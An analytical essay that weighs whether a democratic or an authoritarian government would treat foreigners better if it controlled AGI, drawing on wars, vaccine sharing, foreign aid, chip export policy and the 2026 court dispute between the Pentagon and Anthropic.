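| 2011 | The last American combat troops leave | 120,000 |

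When voters re-elected Bush in 2004, they knew about Abu Ghraib and the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. They turned against his party in the 2006 midterm elections, and he responded by sending about 30,000 more troops. Another 50,000 Iraqi civilians died violently between those elections and the US withdrawal in 2011. In Britain, Tony Blair won another election in 2005, and the official inquiry into his decision to join the war published its report in 2016, nine years after he left office.

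Courts punished some of the people who committed abuses during the Iraq war, but no one for starting it. Military courts convicted eleven soldiers over Abu Ghraib, and in 2024 an American jury ordered a military contractor to pay $42 million to three Iraqis who had been prisoners there. Another court imprisoned four guards from the security company Blackwater for killing civilians in Baghdad's Nisour Square in 2007, but Trump pardoned them in 2020.

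Almost 4,500 American soldiers died in Iraq. As early as 2005, the political scientist John Mueller argued that public support for the war was falling as American casualties rose, much as it had in Korea and Vietnam. Iraqis benefited from voters' anger about the war because American soldiers were dying in it too.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

The United States attacked two more countries in 2026, a more recent test of the same institutions. On 3 January American forces struck Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges. Robinson calls this a kidnapping to obtain Venezuela's oil. Trump did say American oil companies would move in, but Maduro was an authoritarian who had very probably lost the 2024 election he claimed to have won. His vice-president replaced him, so Venezuelans did not immediately get the government they had voted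 for.

The war in Iran was much larger. It began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and Iran's supreme leader was among the first to die. According to Zee News' *US-Israel war with Iran leaves thousands dead*, Iran's government counted 3,468 dead by mid-April, including 1,460 civilians. HRANA, a US-based group of Iranian human rights activists, counted 3,636, including 1,701 civilians and 714 people whose status it could not confirm. HRANA calls its figures minimums because Iran shut down the internet and pressured bereaved families.

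On the first day, a missile hit a school in the city of Minab and killed 168 people, including 110 children, according to Iranian officials. Digi24's *Războiul din Orientul Mijlociu*, which relays BBC reporting, says several investigations found that the missile was American. The US military said it was investigating.

Trump announced in mid-June that he had signed a preliminary peace deal (The New York Times, *The costs of the Iran war*, 2026), but it soon collapsed. In early September, Iran reported that a night of American strikes had killed 18 people, four of them at a wedding (AlaaElDin and Singh, *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*, 2026). By late November, an Iranian official was claiming that this war and a shorter one in 2025 had together killed nearly 7,200 people, according to Iran's state-owned Press TV (*623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli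 attacks on Iran*, 2026).

Americans objected much sooner than they had in 2003. Two weeks into the war, 56% opposed it, according to a poll in NPR's *These are the casualties and cost of the war in Iran* (2026). On 23 June the Senate joined the House in telling Trump to withdraw American forces. This was the first such resolution to pass both chambers since Congress gave itself this power in 1973, according to Khaleej Times' *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026). But a 1983 Supreme Court ruling implies that the resolution has no legal force, because the president has no chance to veto it. The fighting resumed two weeks after the Senate vote.

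Congress also had a law limiting unauthorised wars to 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers* explains how the government avoided that limit. Officials argued that a ceasefire in April had stopped the 60-day count, and on 1 May Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated". In July he notified Congress that they had started again. A binding resolution against the war had failed in the Senate the day after the symbolic one passed, when Trump and party leaders persuaded several Republicans to change their votes.

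In November, Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress. His vice-president, JD Vance, wrote the next day, "The reason we lost is the war" (CBS News, *Vance blames Iran conflict for GOP midterm defeats*, 2026). Trump said the war would end "when I say it ends", and later that month he told reporters he would do it again (JNS, *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’*, 2026). In early December the American navy was still blockading Iranian ports, though Trump had stopped saying he needed either more strikes or a deal.

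Voters took a little over eight months to punish Trump's party for the Iran war, compared with more than three and a half years for the Iraq war. That is an improvement, and authoritarian states have no equivalent. But the penalty fell on members of Congress, while the president who made the decision cannot constitutionally run again. Bush was in the same position in 2006. Selectorate theory gives little reason to expect voters to restrain a president who has no re-election to lose. Vance thought voters wanted to end the war, lower the cost of living, put America first and change relations with Israel. His list doesn't include Iranian deaths, though it is only one politician's explanation, and some voters surely did care about those deaths.

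### Secret operations and the democratic peace

Voters can at least judge a public war, but most American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War were secret. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 secret attempts and six open ones between 1947 and 1989. About 40% of the secret attempts brought a government that America supported to power. She also found that the targeted countries were more likely to suffer civil war and mass killing afterwards. This does not prove that American meddling was the cause, because the United States often chose countries that were already unstable.

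Some of the targets had elected governments. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, and military rulers dominated the country for most of the next three decades. A truth commission later estimated that over 200,000 people died or disappeared in Guatemala's civil war, and it blamed the state for 93% of the abuses it documented. Congress did not investigate the CIA's operations thoroughly until 1975. It then required presidents to report such operations to its intelligence committees. This made the operations easier to challenge, but they were still kept from the public.

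The Soviet Union did similar things, though perhaps less often in elections. Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the two countries to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000, of which 81 were American. The Soviet Union had less need to interfere in its eastern European allies' elections because the communist party always won them.

These operations complicate the "democratic peace", the finding that democracies almost never fight wars against one another. The finding is among the most reliable in international relations, although critics attribute part of it to trade or to the alliance of democracies against the Soviet Union. Sebastian Rosato argued in 2003 that American attacks on elected governments, such as the CIA's operation in Guatemala, undermine the usual explanation that democracies respect one another. Secrecy may also explain the attacks, since voters who would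 have objected to an open attack on a democracy had no chance to do so.

Even if the democratic peace is robust, it protects only people who live in other democracies. Researchers have found much less evidence that democracies are more peaceful towards autocracies, and by V-Dem's count over 70% of the world's people live in autocracies.

Autocracies also differ widely in how often they start conflicts. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Jessica Weeks found that civilian regimes in which senior officials could restrain or remove the leader started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. Rulers who had concentrated power in their own hands started them considerably more often. After Mao's death China resembled the first type, but Xi Jinping, its leader since 2012, has abolished the limit on presidential terms and filled the leadership with his allies. Weeks's evidence suggests that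 this concentration of power should worry China's neighbours more than its lack of free elections.

### Civilians in war

Once a war has started, democracy seems to offer enemy civilians little protection. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco studied all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006). They found no evidence that democracies intentionally killed fewer civilians than other states did, or that signing treaties to protect civilians made a difference. The type of war mattered much more. States killed more civilians in long wars and wars of attrition, and when they were fighting guerrillas or wanted to conquer territory.

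In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Alexander Downes argued that states attack civilians when they become desperate to win or to reduce their own losses, and that elected leaders can be especially anxious to reduce losses because voters dislike casualties. He found that democracies were somewhat more likely than autocracies to target civilians in wars of attrition. One of his examples is Britain's naval blockade of Germany in the First World War, which contributed to several hundred thousand deaths from hunger and disease. The preference for saving one's own soldiers that appeared in the Iran survey experiments therefore also appears in actual wars.

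In a later study, Valentino, Huth and Croco found that democracies lose far fewer of their own soldiers and civilians in war than other states do. They build strong armed forces, join powerful alliances and fight away from home.

These results come from a fairly small number of wars, and a few very large ones strongly influence them. They also compare only states already at war, so they leave out killing outside war, where autocracies have a far worse record.

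### Killing by authoritarian states

In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding deaths in battle. He attributed 138 million of these deaths to totalitarian states, 29 million to other authoritarian states and 2 million to democracies. Nearly all the victims of democracies were foreigners, mostly civilians in cities that democracies bombed during wars.

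Critics have attacked how Rummel produced these numbers. He gathered published estimates, many of them guesses made before archives opened, and chose a figure within the range. His total for the Soviet Union, 62 million, is several times higher than most historians now accept. Tomislav Dulić examined his work on Yugoslavia and found that Rummel had relied on unreliable sources and greatly exaggerated the killing under Tito. Rummel also raised his estimate of colonial deaths from under a million to 50 million after reading about the Congo. Several colonial powers held competitive elections at home, so the gap in killing between democracies and autocracies depends a good deal on who was responsible for those deaths.

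Still, even if Rummel exaggerated the killing by authoritarian states fivefold, they would have killed about 33 million people, far more than his total for all democracies. More important for outsiders, these states often killed people abroad. Rummel attributed 21 million murders to Nazi Germany and 6 million to imperial Japan, together more than thirteen times his total for democracies, and the great majority of the victims were foreigners. Robinson is right that an authoritarian state need not be aggressive, but some of the worst aggressors in history were authoritarian, and their conquests were so destructive partly because nobody at home could object.

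Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the clearest recent example. Vladimir Putin decided on it with a few advisers in February 2022, and within weeks Russia made spreading "false information" about the armed forces a crime punishable by up to 15 years in prison. By the end of 2025, the news site Mediazona and the BBC had identified more than 150,000 dead Russian soldiers by name, over 30 times the number of American soldiers who died in Iraq. Russian voters had no real opportunity to punish Putin for these losses.

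The UN had verified almost 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine by then, and it believes the true number is considerably higher. The verified count is well below the count for Iraq, but Russian forces directly caused most of these deaths. Russia has also sent Ukrainian children to Russia and claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, while the United States never tried to annex Iraq.

### China's wars and the Khmer Rouge

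Robinson says that China has nothing remotely comparable to the American record of aggression. This is true of the twenty-first century but less true of the whole period since the CCP took power in 1949, during which China occupied Tibet, fought in Korea, attacked India in 1962 and had a border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969.

China's worst contribution to suffering abroad was probably in Cambodia, where between 1.5 million and 2 million people died from executions, starvation, disease and forced labour while the Khmer Rouge ruled from 1975 to 1979. China was the regime's main foreign supporter and supplied weapons, money and advisers. Andrew Mertha found in *Brothers in Arms* (2014) that this aid bought China surprisingly little influence, so the Khmer Rouge were not Chinese puppets. But China did not withdraw its support, and when Vietnam invaded Cambodia and drove the Khmer Rouge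 from power, China attacked Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it, in a month-long war that probably killed tens of thousands of people.

The United States also behaved badly. It bombed Cambodia heavily until 1973, and after 1979 it voted to let the Khmer Rouge's government keep Cambodia's seat at the UN because the United States opposed Vietnam and the Soviet Union.

China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its forces killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988 and fought Indian soldiers hand to hand in 2020. Its ships regularly ram Philippine vessels or fire water cannon at them in the South China Sea. These actions are aggressive, but they have killed far fewer people in over four decades than the American invasion of Iraq did in its first month.

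### Restraint or lack of reach

The usual reply to Robinson is that China has harmed fewer foreigners because it could reach fewer of them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States spent about three times as much as China on its armed forces in 2024. The United States has 11 aircraft carriers and hundreds of bases abroad, while China has three carriers and one acknowledged base, in Djibouti. Most of China's wars were on its borders, where it had the power to fight, and AGI could give it much greater reach.

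American history fits this reply well. Sidita Kushi and Monica Duffy Toft counted nearly 400 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019. Over a quarter took place after the Cold War ended, when the United States had no equal, though those years make up only about an eighth of the period. The country seems to have used force more often when it faced fewer constraints.

Because of this difference in reach, China's peaceful decades are weaker evidence of restraint than they look. Suppose, for illustration, that a restrained China would have had a 90% chance of avoiding war since 1979, and an aggressive but weak China a 60% chance. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a restrained China at 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). Peace is therefore some evidence of restraint, even when weakness might explain it. It would be stronger evidence if China had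 passed up easy opportunities to attack.

Robinson could answer that China's capacity has already changed. Its economy has grown more than thirtyfold since 1979, and it now has the world's largest navy by number of ships, yet its use of lethal force has fallen. We would not expect this if states simply attacked when they could. This is a good answer for distant countries such as Brazil or Nigeria, which China could now harm much more easily than before but mostly trades with. It is less convincing for Taiwan, which China openly threatens to take by force and which the American armed forces may have helped to protect.

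The argument about capacity also applies to America. If states use force more often as they gain power, an American government with AGI might intervene abroad much more often than it does now. Anyone who dismisses China's record because China was weak therefore still has to explain why America's record would improve.

The best available explanation is based on how states treat foreigners after conquering them. If one controller had a decisive advantage, everyone on Earth would live under its power, so Robinson's distinction between internal repression and external aggression would no longer hold. How a state treats people it already rules would then matter to everyone. After 1945 the United States occupied western Germany and Japan, helped both become democracies and returned control to them within about ten years. The Soviet Union imposed dictatorships on the countries it occupied and sent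 tanks to crush revolts in East Germany and Hungary. China has never allowed Tibetans or Uyghurs to choose their own government, and it has treated Uyghurs in Xinjiang with great cruelty.

This comparison favours a democratic controller, though not unconditionally. The United States had reason to be generous because it wanted strong allies against the Soviet Union, and a controller without rivals would lack that reason. Iraqis got elections in 2005 but also a civil war. The United States conquered the Philippines around 1900 in a war that killed at least 200,000 civilians, and the country did not gain independence until 1946.

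### World opinion of the two powers

Foreigners increasingly agree with Robinson, or at least dislike America's leadership more than China's. Every year Gallup asks people in most of the world's countries whether they approve of the leadership of the major powers. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* (Ray, Vigers and Ritter) reports the results for 2025, which predate the attacks on Venezuela and Iran. Median approval across countries was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's. Median net approval (the share who approve minus the share who disapprove) was −1 for China and −15 for the United States, the lowest American score on record.

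The Pew Research Center surveyed 42,151 people in 36 countries the following year. Miner (2026) reports in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* that people in most of these countries now saw China more positively than the United States, and that more people had confidence in Xi than in Trump.

These surveys measure opinions about current leaders better than opinions about democracy. Approval of the United States in Gallup's surveys has varied between 30% and 49% since the mid-2000s, depending mainly on who was president, and it fell by eight points in 2025 after Trump returned to office. Germany, a democracy without global military power, came first with 48%, while authoritarian Russia came last with 26%. Gallup also did not ask whom people would trust with a technology that could make one government impossible to resist. A Nigerian who approves of Chinese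 trade might still not want the CCP to control AGI.

The results don't show broad support for China either. Ray and colleagues found that even in the countries most inclined towards China, including Pakistan and Tunisia, people were expressing deep dislike of the United States more than enthusiasm for China. In 45% of the countries surveyed, more people disapproved than approved of both American and Chinese leadership.

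## Covid vaccines and the sharing of scarce technology

Covid-19 vaccines provide the best recent evidence on whether a government would share something valuable with outsiders, a separate question from how governments harm outsiders in war. Nearly every country wanted the vaccines at once, and both democracies and authoritarian states made them, so both had the same scarce technology to share at the same time.

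### Who got the doses

Rich countries bought Covid vaccines early. By November 2020, governments and their partners had ordered 7.48 billion doses, just over half of them for high-income countries, which have 14% of the world's people. By the following June, the United States had bought 1.2 billion doses, according to the World Economic Forum (2021), or about 3.6 per resident, when a full course was usually two. By then, 0.9% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

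COVAX, a pooled scheme that the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners set up in 2020, was supposed to prevent this. It would buy vaccines for all its members and give them free to 92 poorer countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered 910 million, while the world used 9.25 billion (de Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng, 2022, *COVAX, vaccine donations and the politics of global vaccine inequity*). It had started without cash reserves, so richer buyers were ahead of it in the queue. It also depended heavily on a factory in India. India stopped exporting vaccines in April 2021, during a severe second wave, and did not resume until October.

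The United States, a democracy like India, behaved much the same way. In April 2021 it was keeping nearly all its supply, while China was easily the largest exporter, according to Axios' *Where the world's coronavirus vaccines are coming from and going to* (2021). The American government used emergency powers to put its own orders first, and it stockpiled AstraZeneca's vaccine even though its regulator had not approved it. By the end of October, China had exported 1.33 billion doses, the European Union 877 million and the United States 301 million, according to World Trade Organization and International Monetary Fund figures in Mexico Business News' *Vaccine Trade Tracker*.

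The order had changed by mid-2022. The table's numbers come from *Vaccinating the world*, an article by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The article gives American and Chinese exports only as fractions of the EU's, so those two entries are approximate.

| Producer | Doses exported | Doses donated |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 2.2 billion | 475 million |
| China | just over 1.1 billion | 130 million |
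| United States | about 730 million | 542 million |
| India | 230 million | 15 million |
| Russia | 108 million | 1.5 million |

The EEAS was defending the EU's record, and many of the EU's exports were ordinary sales to rich customers such as Japan. Counts of Chinese doses also vary widely. Figures from China Observers for August 2022 add up to about 1.5 billion, while Xinhua's *China has provided over 2.2 billion COVID vaccine doses to world* (2022) gives an official total almost 50% higher. According to the two independent counts, China gave away roughly a tenth of what it supplied, while the United States gave away most of what it exported. Russia signed contracts for nearly 800 million doses but delivered less than 15% of them.

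Foreigners were therefore more likely to get a Chinese dose in the spring of 2021, when doses were scarcest, and a free American or European one later. The United States eventually donated 687 million doses, according to the aid agency USAID (2023). This was more than any other country gave, but the government had promised at least 1.1 billion, according to KFF's *U.S. International COVID-19 Vaccine Donations Tracker* (2023). Britain promised 100 million "surplus" doses within a year and donated about 85 million. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2022) found that the British government was counting them towards its aid budget, which left less for other aid.

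### What the delay cost

The first donated shipment to COVAX was 105,600 doses from France in April 2021. By the end of the year the United States had delivered 43% of the doses it had pledged and Britain 22%. More than half of all the doses donated through COVAX that year arrived in its last six weeks. Many were close to their expiry dates, and health services had little time to prepare for them. At that point 8.5% of people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with over 75% in high-income ones.

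Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) estimated how many deaths more equal sharing of Covid vaccines would have prevented in *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*. They matched a model of the pandemic in 152 countries to what happened up to the end of 2021, then reran it with a similar supply of vaccine divided so that each country could protect an equal proportion of its people. About 1.3 million fewer people died in this simulation. Deaths fell by 39% in low-income countries but rose by 22% in high-income ones, where more people caught the virus later in the year.

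In the model, rich countries could have avoided much of that increase by keeping their restrictions for longer. Worldwide deaths would then have fallen from 133 per 100,000 people to 84, saving about 3.6 million lives. Moore and colleagues call any estimate of how people would have behaved highly speculative. They also looked only at the supply of vaccine, and some poor countries would have struggled to use so many doses so soon.

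In the model, most of the benefit of sharing disappeared when rich countries waited until they had offered vaccines to everyone over 40, because many poor countries had already had large outbreaks. Real donations mostly came even later, but they still saved lives. Gavi (2023), which helped to run COVAX, estimates that the scheme prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries before it closed.

A government that shared everything from the start would have had to ask some of its own voters to die, or to put up with longer lockdowns, so that a larger number of foreigners could live. Few governments of any kind would do that. Storing doses that nobody at home was allowed to use is harder to defend.

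### Voters, customers and allies

Democratic leaders put their voters first and said so. The British government assured the public that it was donating only doses the country did not need. The American government signed contracts that barred it from using doses outside the United States, reportedly because the manufacturers insisted. It had to renegotiate those contracts before it could donate any doses.

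Voters may have been more generous than their leaders thought. In a German survey from autumn 2021, 48% of people wanted to send spare doses to poorer countries and 33% wanted to use them as boosters at home (*Correlates of support for international vaccine solidarity during the COVID-19 pandemic*). In *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 10,000 Germans and found that most objected to the unequal distribution and supported substantial spending to correct it. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* found solid public support for sharing in six European countries, although governments had worried that voters would punish them for it. But by autumn 2021 most of these people could already get two doses, so they were offering to give up only a booster. They might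 have answered differently in January, when their parents were waiting for a first dose.

China could export vaccines early partly because strict controls had kept the virus rare at home. According to Health Policy Watch's *China, not COVAX, Led Vaccine Exports to the World’s Middle Income Countries*, about 95% of the doses it supplied in 2021 were sales, and low-income countries received under 3% of its exports. Nine of the ten largest recipients of its gifts belonged to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. China also wanted to repair a reputation that its early secrecy about the virus had damaged. Paraguay's foreign ministry claimed that China offered the country vaccines on condition that it break off relations with Taiwan.

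Western governments also used vaccines to win friends. Until mid-November 2021, every dose that Spain gave through COVAX went to Latin America, and Portugal sent over a third of its donations directly to former colonies. *The Lancet* reported that donors had chosen the recipients of 75% of the doses COVAX had received from them by October 2021, although COVAX had asked them not to. President Joe Biden said that American donations proved "democracies can deliver", according to Connecticut Public's *Biden Says U.S. Leads The World In Vaccine Donations* (2021).

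His remark suggests that competition with China partly motivated American generosity. De Bengy Puyvallée and Storeng likewise think that the EU gave many doses directly, outside COVAX, because it wanted more diplomatic credit while China was supplying Africa. Poor countries benefited because several possible suppliers wanted their goodwill. A controller of AGI with a decisive advantage would have no such competition and less need of anyone's goodwill.

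### PEPFAR

The American HIV programme PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, is the best reason to expect more from a democracy. By 2003, drugs had made HIV survivable in rich countries, but George W. Bush told Congress that only 50,000 of the more than 4 million Africans who needed them immediately were receiving them. He asked for $15 billion over five years. The House of Representatives approved the programme by 375 votes to 41, and the United States has since spent over $100 billion on it. By 2024 it was supporting treatment for about 20 million people, nearly all of them foreigners.

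The State Department credits PEPFAR with saving about 25 million lives. That estimate depends on a model of what would have happened without the programme, including how much other donors would have spent. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid et al., 2012), an independent study, also found a large effect. It compared nine African countries where PEPFAR concentrated its money with 18 others. Adult death rates had followed similar trends in both groups before the programme began. Afterwards, the odds that an adult would die fell by about 16% more in the nine countries, equivalent to roughly 740,000 deaths prevented by 2008. The study ends before most of the growth in treatment, so the total today could be much higher.

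Bush's religious beliefs and the support of evangelical Christians seem to have mattered more to the creation of PEPFAR than his officials' worry that AIDS would destabilise African states. Neither selectorate theory nor rivalry with another power explains the programme well. Earlier pressure from AIDS activists also helped. In the late 1990s the American government put pressure on South Africa over a law that allowed it to obtain cheaper drugs. Activists disrupted Vice-President Al Gore's campaign events in 1999, and the American government backed down within months. Americans had used their freedom to vote and protest on behalf of people who had no vote in American elections, which is much harder to do under an authoritarian government.

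Authoritarian governments have also been generous with medicine. The Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and gave it about 1.4 billion doses of vaccine over the next two decades. The campaign ended a disease that had been killing around 2 million people a year. So PEPFAR shows that a democracy can be extremely generous to outsiders, but not that only a democracy can be.

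### The aid cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Donald Trump froze American foreign aid. Within two weeks the government exempted HIV treatment, but many clinics had already closed or lost staff, and most prevention work remained frozen. In March the government said it had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes, and in July it closed the agency.

Daniella Cavalcanti and colleagues compared death rates with USAID spending across 133 countries in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions* (*The Lancet*, 2025). They estimated that the agency had prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021. If the cuts lasted, they projected 14 million additional deaths by 2030, with a range of 8.5 million to 19.7 million. About 4.5 million of these deaths would be of children under five.

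These numbers are probably too high. The historical estimate is 4.4 million lives saved a year, but when Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development added up the effects of individual programmes, they got about 3.3 million a year for all American aid. The projection also assumes that nobody replaces the missing money and that the lost programmes were typical, although the government kept some of those that save the most lives. Even a quarter of the projected toll would be 3.5 million deaths, more than the 1.3 million that full sharing of vaccines would have prevented in 2021.

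American institutions gave the recipients some protection. Congress had approved the money, and in July 2025 Republican senators made Trump drop a plan to cancel $400 million for PEPFAR. But in September the Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold about $4 billion of other aid, and these protections did not restore USAID. Britain's centre-left government also announced, in February 2025, that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% to pay for defence, despite having promised to increase aid.

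PEPFAR had survived three changes of president and the whole of Trump's first term, so it was not fragile by the standards of foreign aid. A new government still disrupted it within days, because the people who depended on it had no votes and no legal right to the money. A democratic controller of AGI could likewise begin by sharing its benefits generously and stop after an election. Voters could also replace a selfish government with a more generous one.

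### Who can use AI now

AI differs from vaccines in two ways that affect sharing. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a country could give one away and still have it. But the chips that run it are scarce, and a country can always find more uses for them. Once Americans had the doses they wanted, the rest were worth little at home. A data centre that has served every American customer can always be used to design drugs or better models, so other countries could wait indefinitely for spare capacity.

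The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 Biden's government published a wider rule that let 18 close allies buy freely and capped sales to most other countries. The caps would have covered democracies such as India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, which is also a NATO ally. Trump's government cancelled the rule in May, before companies had to comply. His officials later let two state-backed companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Both countries are authoritarian monarchies. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China a powerful older chip, the H200, if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Money and diplomacy influenced these decisions more than the buyer's form of government did.

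Trump's government also wants other countries to use American AI. In July 2025 he ordered a programme to help companies export complete packages of chips, data centres and models. Anthropic supports this partly because countries that build on American systems would be less likely to adopt Chinese ones. Its chief executive's entente strategy also offers benefits to countries that join the coalition. These countries would get useful technology but could come to depend on a supplier whose policy might change.

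Companies also decide who may use their best models. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because the model was so good at hacking. One Chinese analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its rival had acquired a Gatling gun. The restriction was a reasonable precaution, and it helped many people who never had access. Firefox's developers, for example, fixed flaws that could have exposed users in any country. But an American company chose who would be protected first, and a foreign government with vulnerable hospitals had no right to access.

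Chinese companies have shared more of the technology itself by releasing open-weight models, which nobody can take back. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. American companies have also released open-weight models, but usually ones well behind their best. OpenAI, for example, released two in August 2025 and kept its strongest models closed.

China may become less open as its models improve. Anthropic says Chinese companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, and reports that investors doubt how these companies will make money. Anthropic competes with them, but independent evidence supports its claim. Alibaba, for example, did not publish the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model when it appeared in September 2025. Giving models away helps a company that is behind win users, but makes less sense for one that is ahead. Keeping models closed can also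 be responsible, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and use it to plan an attack. Either reason makes China's present openness weak evidence of what it would do with AGI.

### Technology, income and control

A government that promised to share AGI could mean sharing the technology, the income from it, or control over it, which are very different offers.

Sharing a technology can mean letting people use it or helping them make it. Most governments that shared vaccines sent finished doses. Germany strongly resisted proposals to suspend patents; its vaccine company BioNTech was expected to add 0.5% to national output in 2021. China was more willing to share production, and its companies made 17 manufacturing agreements with 15 countries, with a planned capacity of nearly 2 billion doses a year. Even with patents suspended, poor countries would have needed equipment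 and experienced staff to make the most advanced vaccines. Similarly, a country without data centres would struggle to run an open-weight AGI.

Sharing the income would help such a country more. If AGI did most of the world's work, countries that now live by selling their labour could become poorer even with free access to a model, because foreign companies with more chips could undersell them. A small share of a very large income might prevent this. In 2024 the United States gave about 0.22% of its national income in aid. If AGI made the American economy ten times as large, the same share would be about $650 billion a year, or around $800 for each of the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, compared with a World Bank poverty line of about $1,100 a year. A controller could do a great deal of good without being unusually generous, but the recipients could not prevent cuts like those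 of 2025.

Governments have been most reluctant to share control. COVAX had a committee of independent experts to check that it allocated doses fairly. The committee asked donors to stop earmarking doses but could not force them to. Wealthy governments and drug companies dominated the boards of the organisations behind the scheme.

China says it wants AI to be open to all countries. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become "an exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Two months later, American officials told the United Nations that they rejected centralised international control of AI. Li's proposal is friendlier to poor countries, and helping them train staff and build data centres would be valuable. But it gives them no say in how the Chinese government uses its most powerful models,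 just as the American export programme gives its customers no say in what Washington does. Joint ownership of an AGI project would go further than either.

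## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Americans, unlike foreigners, are supposed to have a say in how the US government uses AI, through the courts, Congress, the press and elections. A dispute tested these institutions in 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI without a supplier's restrictions and Anthropic, an American company, refused to provide it.

### From contract to blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mainly on facts that neither side contested. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive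 hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a promise that the armed forces could use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on surveillance and on AI control of lethal weapons. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons, an objection that better AI could remove. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a problem that better AI would make worse.

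Relations worsened after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic gave the court media reports that identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Officials took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere in future operations, although Amodei told them the company had no objection to that one.

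On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply essential goods. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

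Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth told everyone who did business with the armed forces to stop all business with Anthropic, but he wanted the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Several agencies, including the housing finance regulator, cut off access to Claude that day.

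Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, four days after announcing it. It relied on a four-page memo by one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, who described Anthropic as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could shut down or alter Claude during an operation. It also conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it.

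The appeals court in Washington was more deferential, and in April it declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

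The law in this second case covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task, and that the company's "noble intentions" made no difference. He also raised the possibility that an over-restricted model could shut down in the middle of an operation, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

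| | Lin's court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give Anthropic a hearing first | Unconstitutional | Harmless |
| Result | Blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own contracts |

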